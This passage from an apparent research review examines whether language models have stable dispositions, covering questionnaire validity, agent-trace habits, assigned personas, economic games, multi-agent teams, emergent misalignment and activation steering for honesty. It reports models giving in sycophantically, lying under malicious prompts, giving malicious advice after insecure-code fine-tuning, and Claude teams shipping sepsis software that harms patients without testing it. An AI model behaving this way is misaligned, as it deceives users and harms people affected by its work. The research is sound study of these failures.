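Checking self-descriptions against another language model can make them look more accurate than they are. For responsiveness, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings. The difference is barely statistically significant, but it is a good reason to include human raters when validating a questionnaire.

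### Asking about one specific act

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a later paper whose authors include most of the *Personality Illusion* team, took up the second objection, that the questions were too broad. It used the theory of planned behaviour, according to which the best predictor of an act is the intention to do it in that particular situation. The intention depends on the person's attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

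The researchers asked each model whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in this card game, rather than whether it saw itself as cautious, as a Big Five questionnaire might. Each set of questions had two versions that described different policies, such as relying on one's own judgement or deferring to others when uncertain. They combined these versions with 27 settings of temperature, random seed and system prompt, which gave about 54 observations for each of 11 models on each task. The researchers did not prompt the models to act consistently with their answers.

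| Task | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour with and without the questionnaire in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |

The first two columns use questions about intentions for sycophancy and the card game, and questions about attitudes for honesty. Across all the specific questions for these three tasks, the average correlation between answers and behaviour in the same conversation was 0.40, similar to the figure for people. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 under the same conditions, so the wording of the questions made a large difference.

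On the social bias task, the correlation was −0.59 in the same conversation and −0.66 in separate ones. Models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias showed more of it. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as a success for the theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. That seems generous, since people's reports of their own biases usually have a weak positive correlation with their scores on this kind of test.

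The 0.40 is also a different kind of correlation from Contreras's 0.09. It compares each model with itself under different settings, while Contreras compared different models. Suppose Model A rates its willingness to take risks at 3, 4 and 5 under three settings and turns over 10, 11 and 12 cards. Model B gives the same ratings but turns over 20, 21 and 22. Within each model, the correlation is perfect. But the two models have the same average rating, so we couldn't predict from the questionnaire that Model B takes far more risks.

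Kocielnik and colleagues compared the 11 models with one another and found only weak links between models' average intentions and their average behaviour. On a scale comparable to a correlation, the link was 0.24 in the card game, 0.16 for sycophancy and 0.13 for honesty. One Big Five trait, neuroticism, predicted behaviour better, with higher-scoring models taking fewer risks (0.63). But models with higher openness scores showed more bias, the opposite of what research on people predicts. With so few models, neither of these trait results is strong evidence.

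### Common cause or priming?

A model's answers and behaviour can agree because something stable about the model shapes both, which Kocielnik and colleagues call a common cause. They can also agree because of priming. A model may be more likely to rely on its own judgement if it has just written that it will and can still see that statement. Only a common cause would let researchers use the questionnaire to predict how the model treats someone who never gave it the questionnaire. When researchers ask the questions after a game, the model may instead base its answers on how it has just played.

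Separate conversations help to distinguish the two explanations. The model answers the questions in one conversation and does the task in another, with the same settings but no record of its answers. With this change, the link between answers and behaviour mostly remained for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy. The models' answers about sycophancy were fairly similar in the two set-ups, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour differed, as the last column of the table shows. Models almost never gave in to the user after answering questions about independent judgement in the same conversation, but several of them gave in 75% to 100% of the time when the task was in a separate conversation.

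A safety test that puts the questionnaire and the task in one conversation could therefore badly underestimate sycophancy. The questionnaire was present in one set-up and absent in the other, so the difference in results doesn't mean that sycophancy is random. Researchers would need to run the task twice without the questionnaire to find out whether the sycophancy repeats.

The surviving link for honesty is the best evidence of a common cause, but it is provisional. The two policies for honesty were to match confidence to accuracy and to keep confidence stable. If a model both preferred one policy and followed it more closely, the correlation would be high even if its answers predicted nothing else about its behaviour. The researchers usually check for this by comparing answers under the two policies with the setting held fixed. That check raised the same-conversation correlation from 0.22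 to 0.46 for the card game, reduced it to about zero for sycophancy, and reversed it to −0.37 for honesty. Kocielnik and colleagues consider the check uninterpretable for honesty because the two policies are not opposites.

The honesty link also came mainly from a few models. In separate conversations, three models had correlations of at least 0.86 and seven had correlations of 0.15 or less. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link across all four tasks. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their answers more stable but didn't produce a link in any of the other nine models.

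### When is a questionnaire evidence about conduct towards others?

None of these tasks was a game with another player. The sycophancy task came closest to testing how a model treats others, and it was where the questionnaire answers most clearly failed to predict behaviour once the model could no longer see them.

Experiments with partners give mixed results. The antisocial models in *Social Priors* scored lower than the original model on a trust questionnaire, but sent more money to partners with no record. OLMo, an open model, behaved more as expected, sending a stranger $2.3 before antisocial training and $1.1 afterwards.

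Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, asked agents for their opinion on a topic and how open they were to persuasion, then paired them for a conversation. Another model scored how much they agreed, from 1 to 5. In the main tests, with Gemma 3 12B, agreement averaged 3.76 when the agents had given the same opinion and 1.90 when they had given opposite ones. But pairs who both liked the topic scored 4.8, while pairs who both disliked it scored only 2.6. The scoring model may have scored shared criticism of the topic as disagreement, but that can't explain why, among agents with opposite opinions, the least open ones agreed most. Each agent's prompt gave it a background and sometimes told it to take a firm stance. The prompt could have caused both its survey answers and its behaviour, even if the model itself had no particular disposition.

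A questionnaire cannot usefully rank models by their behaviour if they all act alike. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models chose between actions in everyday scenarios, and the values behind their choices were nearly identical. Asking a model to reason about its values first may not make it act on them. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested models on 4,941 scenarios and found that the dialogue they wrote often departed from their stated values, even after explicit reasoning.

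A questionnaire is good evidence of how a model treats others if it asks about a specific act, such as doing what the model announced it would do, and if researchers have shown that the answers predict that act in a separate conversation. To be useful for choosing between models, the answers must also predict which models do the act more often. A high agreeableness score meets none of these conditions, so it is little reason to expect a model to cooperate.

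Even a specific question can fail to predict behaviour that depends on the other players. The private plans in Shi and colleagues' experiment were much like answers to questions about intentions, but they rarely showed which announcements GPT-5.2 would break in the Volunteer's Dilemma, because it usually changed its move after hearing the others. A better questionnaire for games would have separate questions for each situation, such as what the model would do after a partner cooperates and after a partner defects.

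## Do models show consistent traits in ordinary work outside games?

Models' working habits carry over to some extent from one kind of task to another. The best-documented habits are ways of planning and writing, which are weak evidence of whether a model cooperates, trusts or deceives. Behaviour in games may help predict how well a team of agents works, but there is no good evidence yet that models that cooperate in games also cooperate at work.

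### Habits in records of agents at work

Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 records of agents at work from 21 public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The work included fixing software, answering research questions, talking to users and doing office work. The researchers discarded unusable records and sampled at most 30 for each combination of model, kind of task and harness. This left 27,803 records, covering 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses.

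The researchers described each record with 318 features. For 211 of these, a language model labelled every step with actions such as planning, reasoning or executing, and the researchers calculated how often each action occurred, when, and what followed it. The other 107 features describe the agent's wording, such as how often it wrote "we" or used negations.

The models had worked on different tasks in different harnesses, so Zhao and colleagues estimated the average effect of each kind of task and each harness and subtracted it. They then applied three filters:

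| Filter | What a feature had to do | Threshold | Features left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability within a task | Give similar averages in two random halves of a model's records | Reliability of 0.7 | 179 |
| Consistency across tasks | Put models in a similar order in different kinds of task | Average correlation of 0.3 | 118 |
| Differences between models | Vary enough from model to model | Intraclass correlation of 0.10 | 79 |

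About a third of the habits that repeated within a task (61 of 179) did not carry over to other kinds of task, so they are narrow traits at best.

The filters test whether models keep the same ranking on a trait across contexts, not whether their levels stay the same. Planning could therefore pass even if every model planned much less when talking to customers than when coding.

Zhao and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.3 because correlations between people's behaviour in different situations rarely exceed it, although many of those correlations come from single acts rather than averages. The 79 features that met the threshold had an average correlation across tasks of 0.49. At that level, a model in the upper half on a feature in one kind of task has about a 66% chance of being in the upper half on it in another.

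A single record is still a poor guide to the model that produced it. Even after adjustment for task and harness, differences between models accounted for less than a quarter of the variation between records for 56 of the 79 features.

### Six factors of planning and style

The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of features that rise and fall together, and found six factors:

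| Factor | What a high-scoring model does |
|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step |
| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just observed before acting |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes |
| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with interjections such as "Great" |
| Absolutist | Uses many negations and words such as "always" |

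Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.98 standard deviations above the average model on the planful factor, and GPT-5.1 scored 2.65 below it. In one task, GPT-5.1 ran long batches of commands without restating its plan. OpenAI usually hides its reasoning models' full reasoning, so some of their plans may be missing from the records. But GPT-4.1, which does no hidden reasoning, also scored well below average (−1.10), so hidden reasoning probably doesn't fully explain the low scores.

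The labels behind the planful and deliberate factors are not very reliable. When a person labelled 56 of the steps that the language model had labelled, their agreement was only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model found planning in 22 of these steps and the person found it in 11, so the planful factor may partly measure phrases that sound like plans.

The published scores list Claude Opus 4.5 twice, once with a release date in its name and once without. The two entries are probably the same model, which would make them an accidental repeat test. They differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations on five of the factors, compared with about 1.1 for two models picked at random, but by 3.0 on the absolutist factor. That factor was also the least stable when Zhao and colleagues repeated their analysis without one kind of task, so it is weak evidence of a trait.

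None of the six factors measures how a model treats others. Even the "responsible" factor does not, because a model can write "we" and "please" while breaking a promise. The researchers also excluded 2,162 records for involving several agents, though these would have been the most useful for studying cooperation, trust and deceit.

The factors barely correlated with models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire (average absolute correlation 0.11). More energetic models described themselves as barely more extraverted (0.07), and more responsible ones as slightly less agreeable (−0.20). This fits the other evidence on questionnaires but adds little to it, because saying "please" is a poor measure of agreeableness.

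Newer models tended to be more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date), less responsible (−0.68) and less energetic (−0.53). The changes can be abrupt. GPT-5.2 scored −1.62 on the planful factor, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.71. More planful models also succeeded at more tasks (a correlation of 0.38). Zhao and colleagues conclude that planfulness directly helps, but newer models are also more capable in other ways, which could explain the correlation.

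### Habits of the model or the harness?

An agent's habits depend heavily on its harness and settings. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 records of coding agents. Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with the harness's own editing tool in a generic harness, compared with 92% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programmers. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to extra high increased its average number of actions per task from 24 to 43.

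Each combination of model, harness and settings still had a recognisable style. Badertdinov and Golubev summarised each of 111 combinations with eight measures, such as how much it explored the code and how often it ran tests. They calculated these profiles separately for two sets of software projects, then matched each profile in one set to the most similar one in the other. The matched profiles came from the same combination 85.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% by chance. In another test, with 16 combinations and five programming languages, 90.3% of matches were correct.

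Differences in ability don't fully explain these styles. Badertdinov and Golubev found 60 pairs of agents that shared a harness and solved almost the same share of tasks, and every pair differed clearly on at least two of six measures of how they worked. But the matching results don't show that a model keeps its style when the harness changes. The combinations had also worked on different mixes of tasks, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

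*Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) compared two versions of a model, trained in different ways, in four harnesses. By its measure, the mix of actions differed at least 59 times as much between harnesses as between the two versions. Two unrelated models would probably differ much more than these versions did, so the result doesn't show that the harness matters more than the choice of model. Still, anyone comparing models in different harnesses can easily mistake a harness's effect for a model's trait. Zhao and colleagues subtracted each harness's average effect, but this would not remove one model's unusual reaction to a particular harness.

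An agent may also behave consistently on repeated attempts at one task but not across tasks. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) compared about 9,000 records from six older coding agents. They scored consistency by which features of a record, such as its length or number of errors, drove a statistical prediction of success, with 1 meaning that the pattern was always the same. An agent based on Llama 405B scored 0.35 on repeated attempts at the same task but only 0.07 across tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 0.8 on both. However, the large gap between the Llama agents and the others disappeared when they compared the features directly, and the Llama agents' harness may also have contributed to it, so the result is weak evidence about the models themselves.

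### Deciding, advising and carrying out a task

In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested behaviour closer to social dispositions, including fairness, sincerity and obedience. They wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour, each with a choice between two reasonable actions. In one scenario, six bags of groceries are mixed up, and the model can sort them or leave them in the bags.

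The scenarios gave the model one of four kinds of role, called registers: deciding what it would do itself, advising a user about everyday life, recommending a strategy for a task, or carrying out a task. The study tested nine small and medium-sized open models. Within a register, each model's profile of 20 rates was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.93 between two halves of the scenarios.

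The average correlation between registers was 0.76, and correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. The two kinds of advice agreed most (0.89). Deciding for oneself and carrying out a task agreed less (0.63), so asking a model what it would do is an imperfect guide to how it will carry out a task. The rates themselves also differed between the four registers, by 23.4 percentage points from highest to lowest for a typical model and pattern.

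The figure of 0.76 compares each model with itself, so it isn't evidence that models keep their rank. If every model usually chose the organised option and rarely the unethical one, whatever the register, each would have a high correlation between registers even if the models did not differ from one another. Subtracting the average model's behaviour in each register, as Mischel and Shoda did with their campers, would show how much of each model's profile is distinctive.

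### Does behaviour in games predict conduct at work?

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 open-weight models both in games and on a work task. Each model played six economic games, then supplied all the agents for a series of teams that analysed a dataset and wrote a scientific report. The teams shared one budget, and the project could fail if the money ran out. A separate language model scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

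The researchers used all six games together to predict the scores, while adjusting for the models' size and ability. In five of the games, it is fairly clear which behaviour is more cooperative. The table shows whether more of that behaviour went with better or worse reports:

| Cooperative behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making more effort in Weakest Link | Better | Worse | Worse |
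| Contributing more to prevent a shared loss | Better | Better | Worse |
| Taking less from a common pool | Better | Worse | Unclear |
| Taking less when players can punish one another | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Giving more to one's own group | Worse | Better | Worse |

Cooperative behaviour was associated with better scores in only six of the 15 cases. If a general tendency to cooperate improved teamwork, we would expect this association in most cases.

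In the sixth game, which gave the most consistent result, models that withdrew more from a shared pool wrote worse reports on all three measures. Kumar and colleagues interpret low withdrawal as conserving resources for the group. But players also need to withdraw resources to do their share of the work. If all ten players withdraw 6 units, each group produces about 54 units, just above the 50 needed for a reward. If they all withdraw 5, each group produces about 23 and nobody gets the reward. Withdrawing less is therefore cooperative only down to a certain point, below which it hurts the group.

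The evidence for all these links is also weaker than the paper's narrow margins of error suggest. Its analysis uses 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, but each model's game scores are the same in every combination, so only 41 models are being compared. The analysis predicts the results from 11 characteristics of each model and has no term for other differences between models. Some of the links it reports as firm are therefore probably due to chance.

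A good report isn't necessarily evidence of cooperation. Kumar and colleagues looked for cooperative language in the teams' discussions, such as words about joint action or saving resources, and found no statistically significant link with cooperation in the games. They also found that prompting agents to consider what others were thinking made models slightly more cooperative in the games, but in the science teams it improved only the completeness of the reports.

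No published study seems to compare the same models' choices in games with their cooperative acts in realistic work. Affonso describes negotiation in ordinary language as untested. The science teams' records might allow a first test, because the agents spent from a shared budget. Researchers could check whether models that took more from the common pool in the game also spent more of that budget, after adjusting for how much each model normally writes.

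## Do assigned roles, partners and long interactions change a model's dispositions?

One line in a prompt can stop a normally cooperative model from cooperating at all. Partners and long interactions have subtler effects, which vary widely between models. Most of these changes look like reactions to what the model has just read, so a model could still respond consistently to each kind of situation. But few studies have checked whether the reactions recur in new situations or how long they last.

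### Assigned characters

In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against five fixed strategies. A prompt gave the model a score from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, even with partners that always did. However, the prompt described that score as being highly competitive and putting self-interest first, which is close to telling the model to defect. The other four traits had little effect on cooperation.

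With agreeableness at 5, both models cooperated more, but GPT-5 stayed more guarded than GPT-4o towards partners that always defected or chose at random. Instructing models to be selfish hides the differences between them, but instructing them to be kind still leaves room for them to differ in how they treat a partner that exploits them.

GPT-5 also became more cooperative when the prompt included its own questionnaire scores. It had often defected in the last round, but it now cooperated almost every time with partners that reciprocated. If its self-description had already been guiding its play, restating it should have made little difference.

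*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) argues that each model has biases that persist whatever character it plays. In its three-player public-good game, Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed about 2% of the time when playing a selfish character, Mistral Large 1% and GPT-4o never. The paper interprets Claude's 2% as a prosocial tendency that resists the instruction, but there were so few runs that 2% is only a handful of contributions. The selfish instruction mainly made the three models behave almost identically.

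The cooperative instruction is better evidence of lasting differences between models. When playing a cooperative character, GPT-4o contributed much more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral contributed about equally in both languages and less than Claude. So the differences that lasted were mostly in how each model carried out an instruction.

### Offers, replies and the meaning of a trait

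Assigning a model a character can change the offers it makes without consistently changing how it responds to offers. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) gave 17 small open models one of five characters, from fair to ruthless, and had them play an ultimatum game over €40. Proposers could split the money equally or keep €32, and responders accepted or rejected an offer of €8. The share of equal offers fell from 91% for the fairest character to 17% for the most ruthless. Acceptance of the €8 offer showed no steady trend, at 69% for the fairest character, 92% for the middle one and 75% for the most ruthless.

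The models' explanations changed with the character, even where their choices didn't. The word "fairness" appeared in 89% of explanations from the fairest characters and 9% of those from the most ruthless.

One likely reason for the uneven response is that a ruthless person could accept a poor offer out of greed for the €8 or refuse it out of spite. Prompting can still change how models reply to offers. When Ferraz and colleagues spelled out what each character implied for the payoffs, the correlation between ruthlessness and acceptance in five of the models went from −0.29 to 0.46.

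Models also varied widely around the average. The character accounted for 37% of the variation in offers and the model for 23%, but for replies the figures were 4% and 42%. Replies may therefore reveal more about the model than offers do. However, five of the 17 models accepted every offer, and they may have done so because €8 is more than nothing rather than because they tolerate unfairness.

A model can also interpret a trait word differently from the researcher who chose it. *Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) put models in a simulation of Milgram's obedience experiment. In an earlier study of people, more agreeable participants had given stronger shocks, but the models showed the opposite pattern. GPT-4o's most agreeable characters all withdrew before the point where the victim stops answering, while its least agreeable ones rarely withdrew. The models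 apparently treated "agreeable" as meaning kind, whereas in people it also includes going along with an experimenter. In the ultimatum game, raising a trait by one step on a nine-step scale sometimes moved behaviour in the wrong direction.

### One character in three kinds of task

In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) used adjectives such as "very unkind" and "very selfish" to give every agent in a team the same disagreeable character. Teams wrote software, developed research ideas or bargained over a price. The table shows results without and then with this character. Software and research scores are the average number of milestones reached.

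| Model | Software | Research | Bargains that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.9 to 9.5 | 10.5 to 3.5 | 37% to 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.7 to 8.8 | 9.7 to 5.8 | 18% to 0% |
| Grok-3 | 14.4 to 10.9 | 17.0 to 11.8 | 0% throughout |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 to 12.4 | 10.5 to 10.8 | at least 31% to 0% |

Keluskar and colleagues conclude that the character barely affects software work, because code has to run no matter how rudely the agents talk to one another. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Three of the four models reached fewer milestones in software too, and a study with only five software tasks could easily have missed a real effect.

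The assigned character did not lower Claude's scores in software or research, but it kept Claude from making any deals. Claude's resistance to an assigned character therefore depends on the task.

Some of these effects seem to come from the insulting adjectives. Keluskar and colleagues also tried a milder description of someone who is candid, sceptical of consensus and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy. With this description, GPT-4o's research score recovered to 8.9 and its rate of deals to 16%, while DeepSeek's research score hardly recovered, reaching only 6.1. The milder description also changes the character slightly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adjectives. But it does show that the two models, which look alike under the harsher prompt, respond differently to a milder one.

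Models can also stay in character when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. In *MafiaPersona*, models playing anxious characters sounded more nervous in all five model families tested, even though revealing a character made a player less likely to survive the game. Most characters were harder to spot. Two methods for identifying characters agreed 26.7% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

### Personality questions before and after a game

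A model's answers about itself can change even when nobody assigns it a new character. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) gave four models personality questions before and after three-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. The study covers more than 3,500 games of five rounds each. In every round, the players exchanged short messages and then chose separately how to treat each opponent. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt warned that the player with the lowest score would be shut down.

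Each player received one of three system prompts. The default prompt described the model as "a competitive game player". The benevolent prompt added that the player valued cooperation and honesty, and the malicious prompt told it to win by any means, including lying. Some groups had three default players and others had one player of each kind.

Chang and colleagues tracked only the default player. It answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits, including six cooperative ones, such as agreeableness, and four antisocial ones, such as a willingness to manipulate people. These are the average changes in the four antisocial scores, in percentage points:

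| Model | Three default players | One of each kind | One of each, repeating the system prompt | One of each, repeating the prompt and restating the model's own traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +11 | +35 | +42 | +10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +14 | +23 | +34 | −3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −8 | −7 | +9 | −16 |

Llama and DeepSeek gave more antisocial answers after playing, and the shift was larger when one partner was malicious. Llama's cooperative scores also fell, by an average of 14 points in the mixed groups. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b hardly changed, and Qwen became less antisocial.

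The four models had similar agreeableness scores before they played. In at least 97% of games, each model had beforehand given the agreeable answer to more than 85% of the questions about that trait. After games in mixed groups, Llama's score had fallen by 32 points, while gpt-oss-120b's had not changed. Testing the models only before the games would have missed this difference.

Repeating the system prompt before every response made most of the shifts worse. Chang and colleagues find this counterintuitive, because they suspect that models drift when early instructions lose influence as a conversation grows. But the prompt they repeated describes the model as competitive, so repeating it may have made the model more competitive. The games were also short, averaging under 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so early instructions had little time to lose influence.

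Adding the model's own initial traits to the repeated prompt worked better than repetition alone in 33 of 40 comparisons. Before play, the researchers noted which traits a model strongly endorsed, then added matching statements, such as one about treating other people with kindness and respect. But these statements came from the same collection as the test questions, so some of the improvement may come from the model agreeing with what it had just read.

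These results all come from models' answers to questions, and such answers have predicted models' behaviour poorly. The study's closest measure of behaviour is the default player's win rate. For three of the four models, this was higher with restated traits than with repetition alone, but winning is not evidence of cooperation.

A change in a model's answers after a game may come from the writing it did rather than from the other players. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had eight copies of a Qwen3 model talk in pairs for 30 rounds about how to divide a budget. The copies' answers to an unrelated Big Five questionnaire moved about 0.18 points per trait more, on a five-point scale, than those of copies that had no discussion. Copies that wrote a similar amount alone showed about three quarters of that extra movement,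 and the difference between talking and writing alone could be due to chance.

Chang and colleagues had no comparison group of models writing alone, so some of the shift among default players may come from the length or subject of the text. Their comparison of the two kinds of group is more convincing because both played the same games for the same number of rounds. The gap of about 25 points for Llama is good evidence that partners matter.

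### Long conversations

Models can drift away from their usual Assistant character in longer interactions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises an earlier study that found significant drift in Llama 2 70B within eight rounds of conversation with itself.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how closely models' internal activity matched the Assistant character over conversations of up to 15 turns. The match stayed close in conversations about coding and writing, but weakened much more when a simulated user discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI.

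Models may be more likely to drift from their original character when a coding session runs for thousands of steps. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models on records of long programming sessions and found that some drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compacting the record, which agents do when it gets too long, did not reliably restore the original character. The models read sessions produced by other models, so their own work might affect them differently. These studies measured character and manner, not whether a model became less honest or cooperative.

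### Working in a team

The best evidence that working with other agents changes a model's behavior comes from work tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000.

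Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases meant treating at least 27 patients, for an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore could not achieve both safety and savings and had to choose between them. Teams usually favored savings more than a single agent did.

The share of the cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for Claude Mythos Preview's teams than for a single Mythos agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos and 12 to 17 for the other four models. How much a model changes in a team is therefore not a stable trait, even across these two tasks.

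Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the sepsis transcripts for signs of what went wrong. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, to notice that it would harm patients, and to attempt a repair when they did notice. Across models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on average, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for these three behaviours. The same explanation worked less well for the news task, where it consistently accounted for some of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

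Telling agents to review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one programmer with authority over the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements. This suggests that the models had not lost their general disposition toward safety. Each programmer had a small part of the job and tended to stay within it, which is often what a user wants. Claude may be disposed to repair a dangerous system only when it is responsible for the whole system.

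### Has the disposition changed?

If Llama gives more ruthless answers whenever it has played a ruthless partner, that reaction is itself stable, much like the conditional profiles that psychologists have found in people. It refutes only the claim that Llama has the same character regardless of its partner. An erratic model's answers would also change after a game, but in a different direction each time.

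Chang and colleagues used new agents in each game, and the larger shifts they found are far too consistent to be chance, so the shifts repeat on average. But their published averages combine the three games. Finding the same shift in each game separately, and then in a game with different rules, would be much better evidence of a conditional profile.

It also matters whether the change reverses when the partner leaves. A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so erasing everything the model has read since the start removes the change. It is less clear what happens when the partner leaves but the record remains. Chang and colleagues asked their questions straight after the last round, with the whole game still in the model's context. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) replaced one member of established pairs of agents, and the remaining agent mostly kept the habit it had acquired.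 Erasing both agents' memories ended the habit, as did fixing the problem that had caused it.

Such a habit is little help in predicting how the model will behave in a new conversation. But if an agent has a lasting memory, its disposition really has changed, even though the model's has not. Researchers could measure how much by having an agent play a selfish partner and then a reciprocating one, and comparing it with an agent that wrote the same amount alone before meeting the reciprocating partner. If the two agents soon cooperated equally often, the first was only responding to its current partner. If a gap lasted, a description of the first agent's disposition would have to include its past partners as part of the condition.

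## What inside a model or its training could produce a general disposition?

If a model were honest in games, at work and in conversation, the cause could be a shared feature inside the network, a pattern of activity that affects behaviour in many situations. The model could also have learned an honest default character in training, such as the Assistant, and be honest wherever it plays that character. But it might instead have learned many narrow habits, each rewarded in one kind of situation. Or it might imitate whatever character the text suggests, and so be consistent only when different prompts suggest similar characters.

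These explanations predict different results when someone changes the model or the text:

| Explanation | After training against lying in one game | After the text gives the model a new name or role |
|---|---|---|
| Shared feature | Less lying everywhere, if the training changed the feature | Little change, unless the text affects the feature |
| Default character | Less lying everywhere, and related traits change too | A large change if another character takes over |
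| Narrow habits | Less lying in that game and similar ones | Little change if the task is the same |
| Imitation | Less lying where the text suggests the same character | Behaviour follows the new character |

More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, a network might represent its default character with a shared feature and still have narrow habits in situations that its training covered heavily.

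### Broad effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write code with security holes without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the models gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It suggests that the examples taught the models more than a narrow coding habit.

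The same code had no such effect when the user in each example requested it for a computer security class. The idea that models have a default character explains this well, because a helpful programmer might provide insecure code for a class, but only a malicious one would slip security holes into a stranger's code. The change of character was incomplete, though, because the fine-tuned models still sometimes behaved normally.

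*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned on risky financial data. On MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the fine-tuned model scored 46.2% for honesty, compared with 56.3% for the original. The fine-tuning therefore reduced honesty well beyond finance, but only moderately.

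Herbster and colleagues also summarise work by Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025), who found that training on different harmful datasets changed models' internal activity in similar ways. Using a method called activation steering, Soligo's team could produce or remove the misconduct with a single "misalignment direction" in that activity, which is evidence for a shared feature.

### How to find a direction and add it

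While a model reads and writes, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to those numbers. To find a direction for honesty and use it, a researcher can:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the trait. Herbster and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security hole, and the affected user asked about it. One prompt in each pair told the model to report truthfully and the other told it to deflect.
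2. Have the model answer both prompts, and record the activations at one layer, averaged over each answer.
3. Subtract the average for the dishonest answers from the average for the honest ones. The result, v, is the direction.
4. Add a multiple of v to the activations at that layer while the model writes something new.

If h is the original list of activations and α is the strength, the new list is:

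h′ = h + αv

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, which averaged (3, 1) in honest answers and (1, 1) in dishonest ones. The direction would be the difference between those averages, (2, 0). Adding it at a strength of 0.5 would turn activations of (1, 4) into (2, 4), and a negative strength would push them the other way.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an automated version, called persona vectors, which starts from only a written description of a trait. A later study found ten such vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and showed that combining them could adjust several traits at once.

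Adding the same vector to every word can make a model repetitive and less capable. Herbster and colleagues therefore developed methods that leave a word alone if its activations already look honest. One of these methods measures p, the activations' position along the direction. If p is below a threshold, the method moves the activations to a target position:

target = μ + ασ

Here μ is the average position of the honest training answers and σ is their standard deviation. At α = 0, the method moves dishonest-looking activations to the average honest position, and higher values push them further.

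### One honesty direction in several settings

Casey and colleagues tested this method in Four Bridges, the game in which one agent secretly knows which room is deadly. The informed agent was Qwen3.6-27B and the others were copies of Gemma 4 31B. The researchers also tested CATCH, a training method that rewards honest answers while disturbing the model's input to make the lesson more robust. Each row of the table covers 49 runs:

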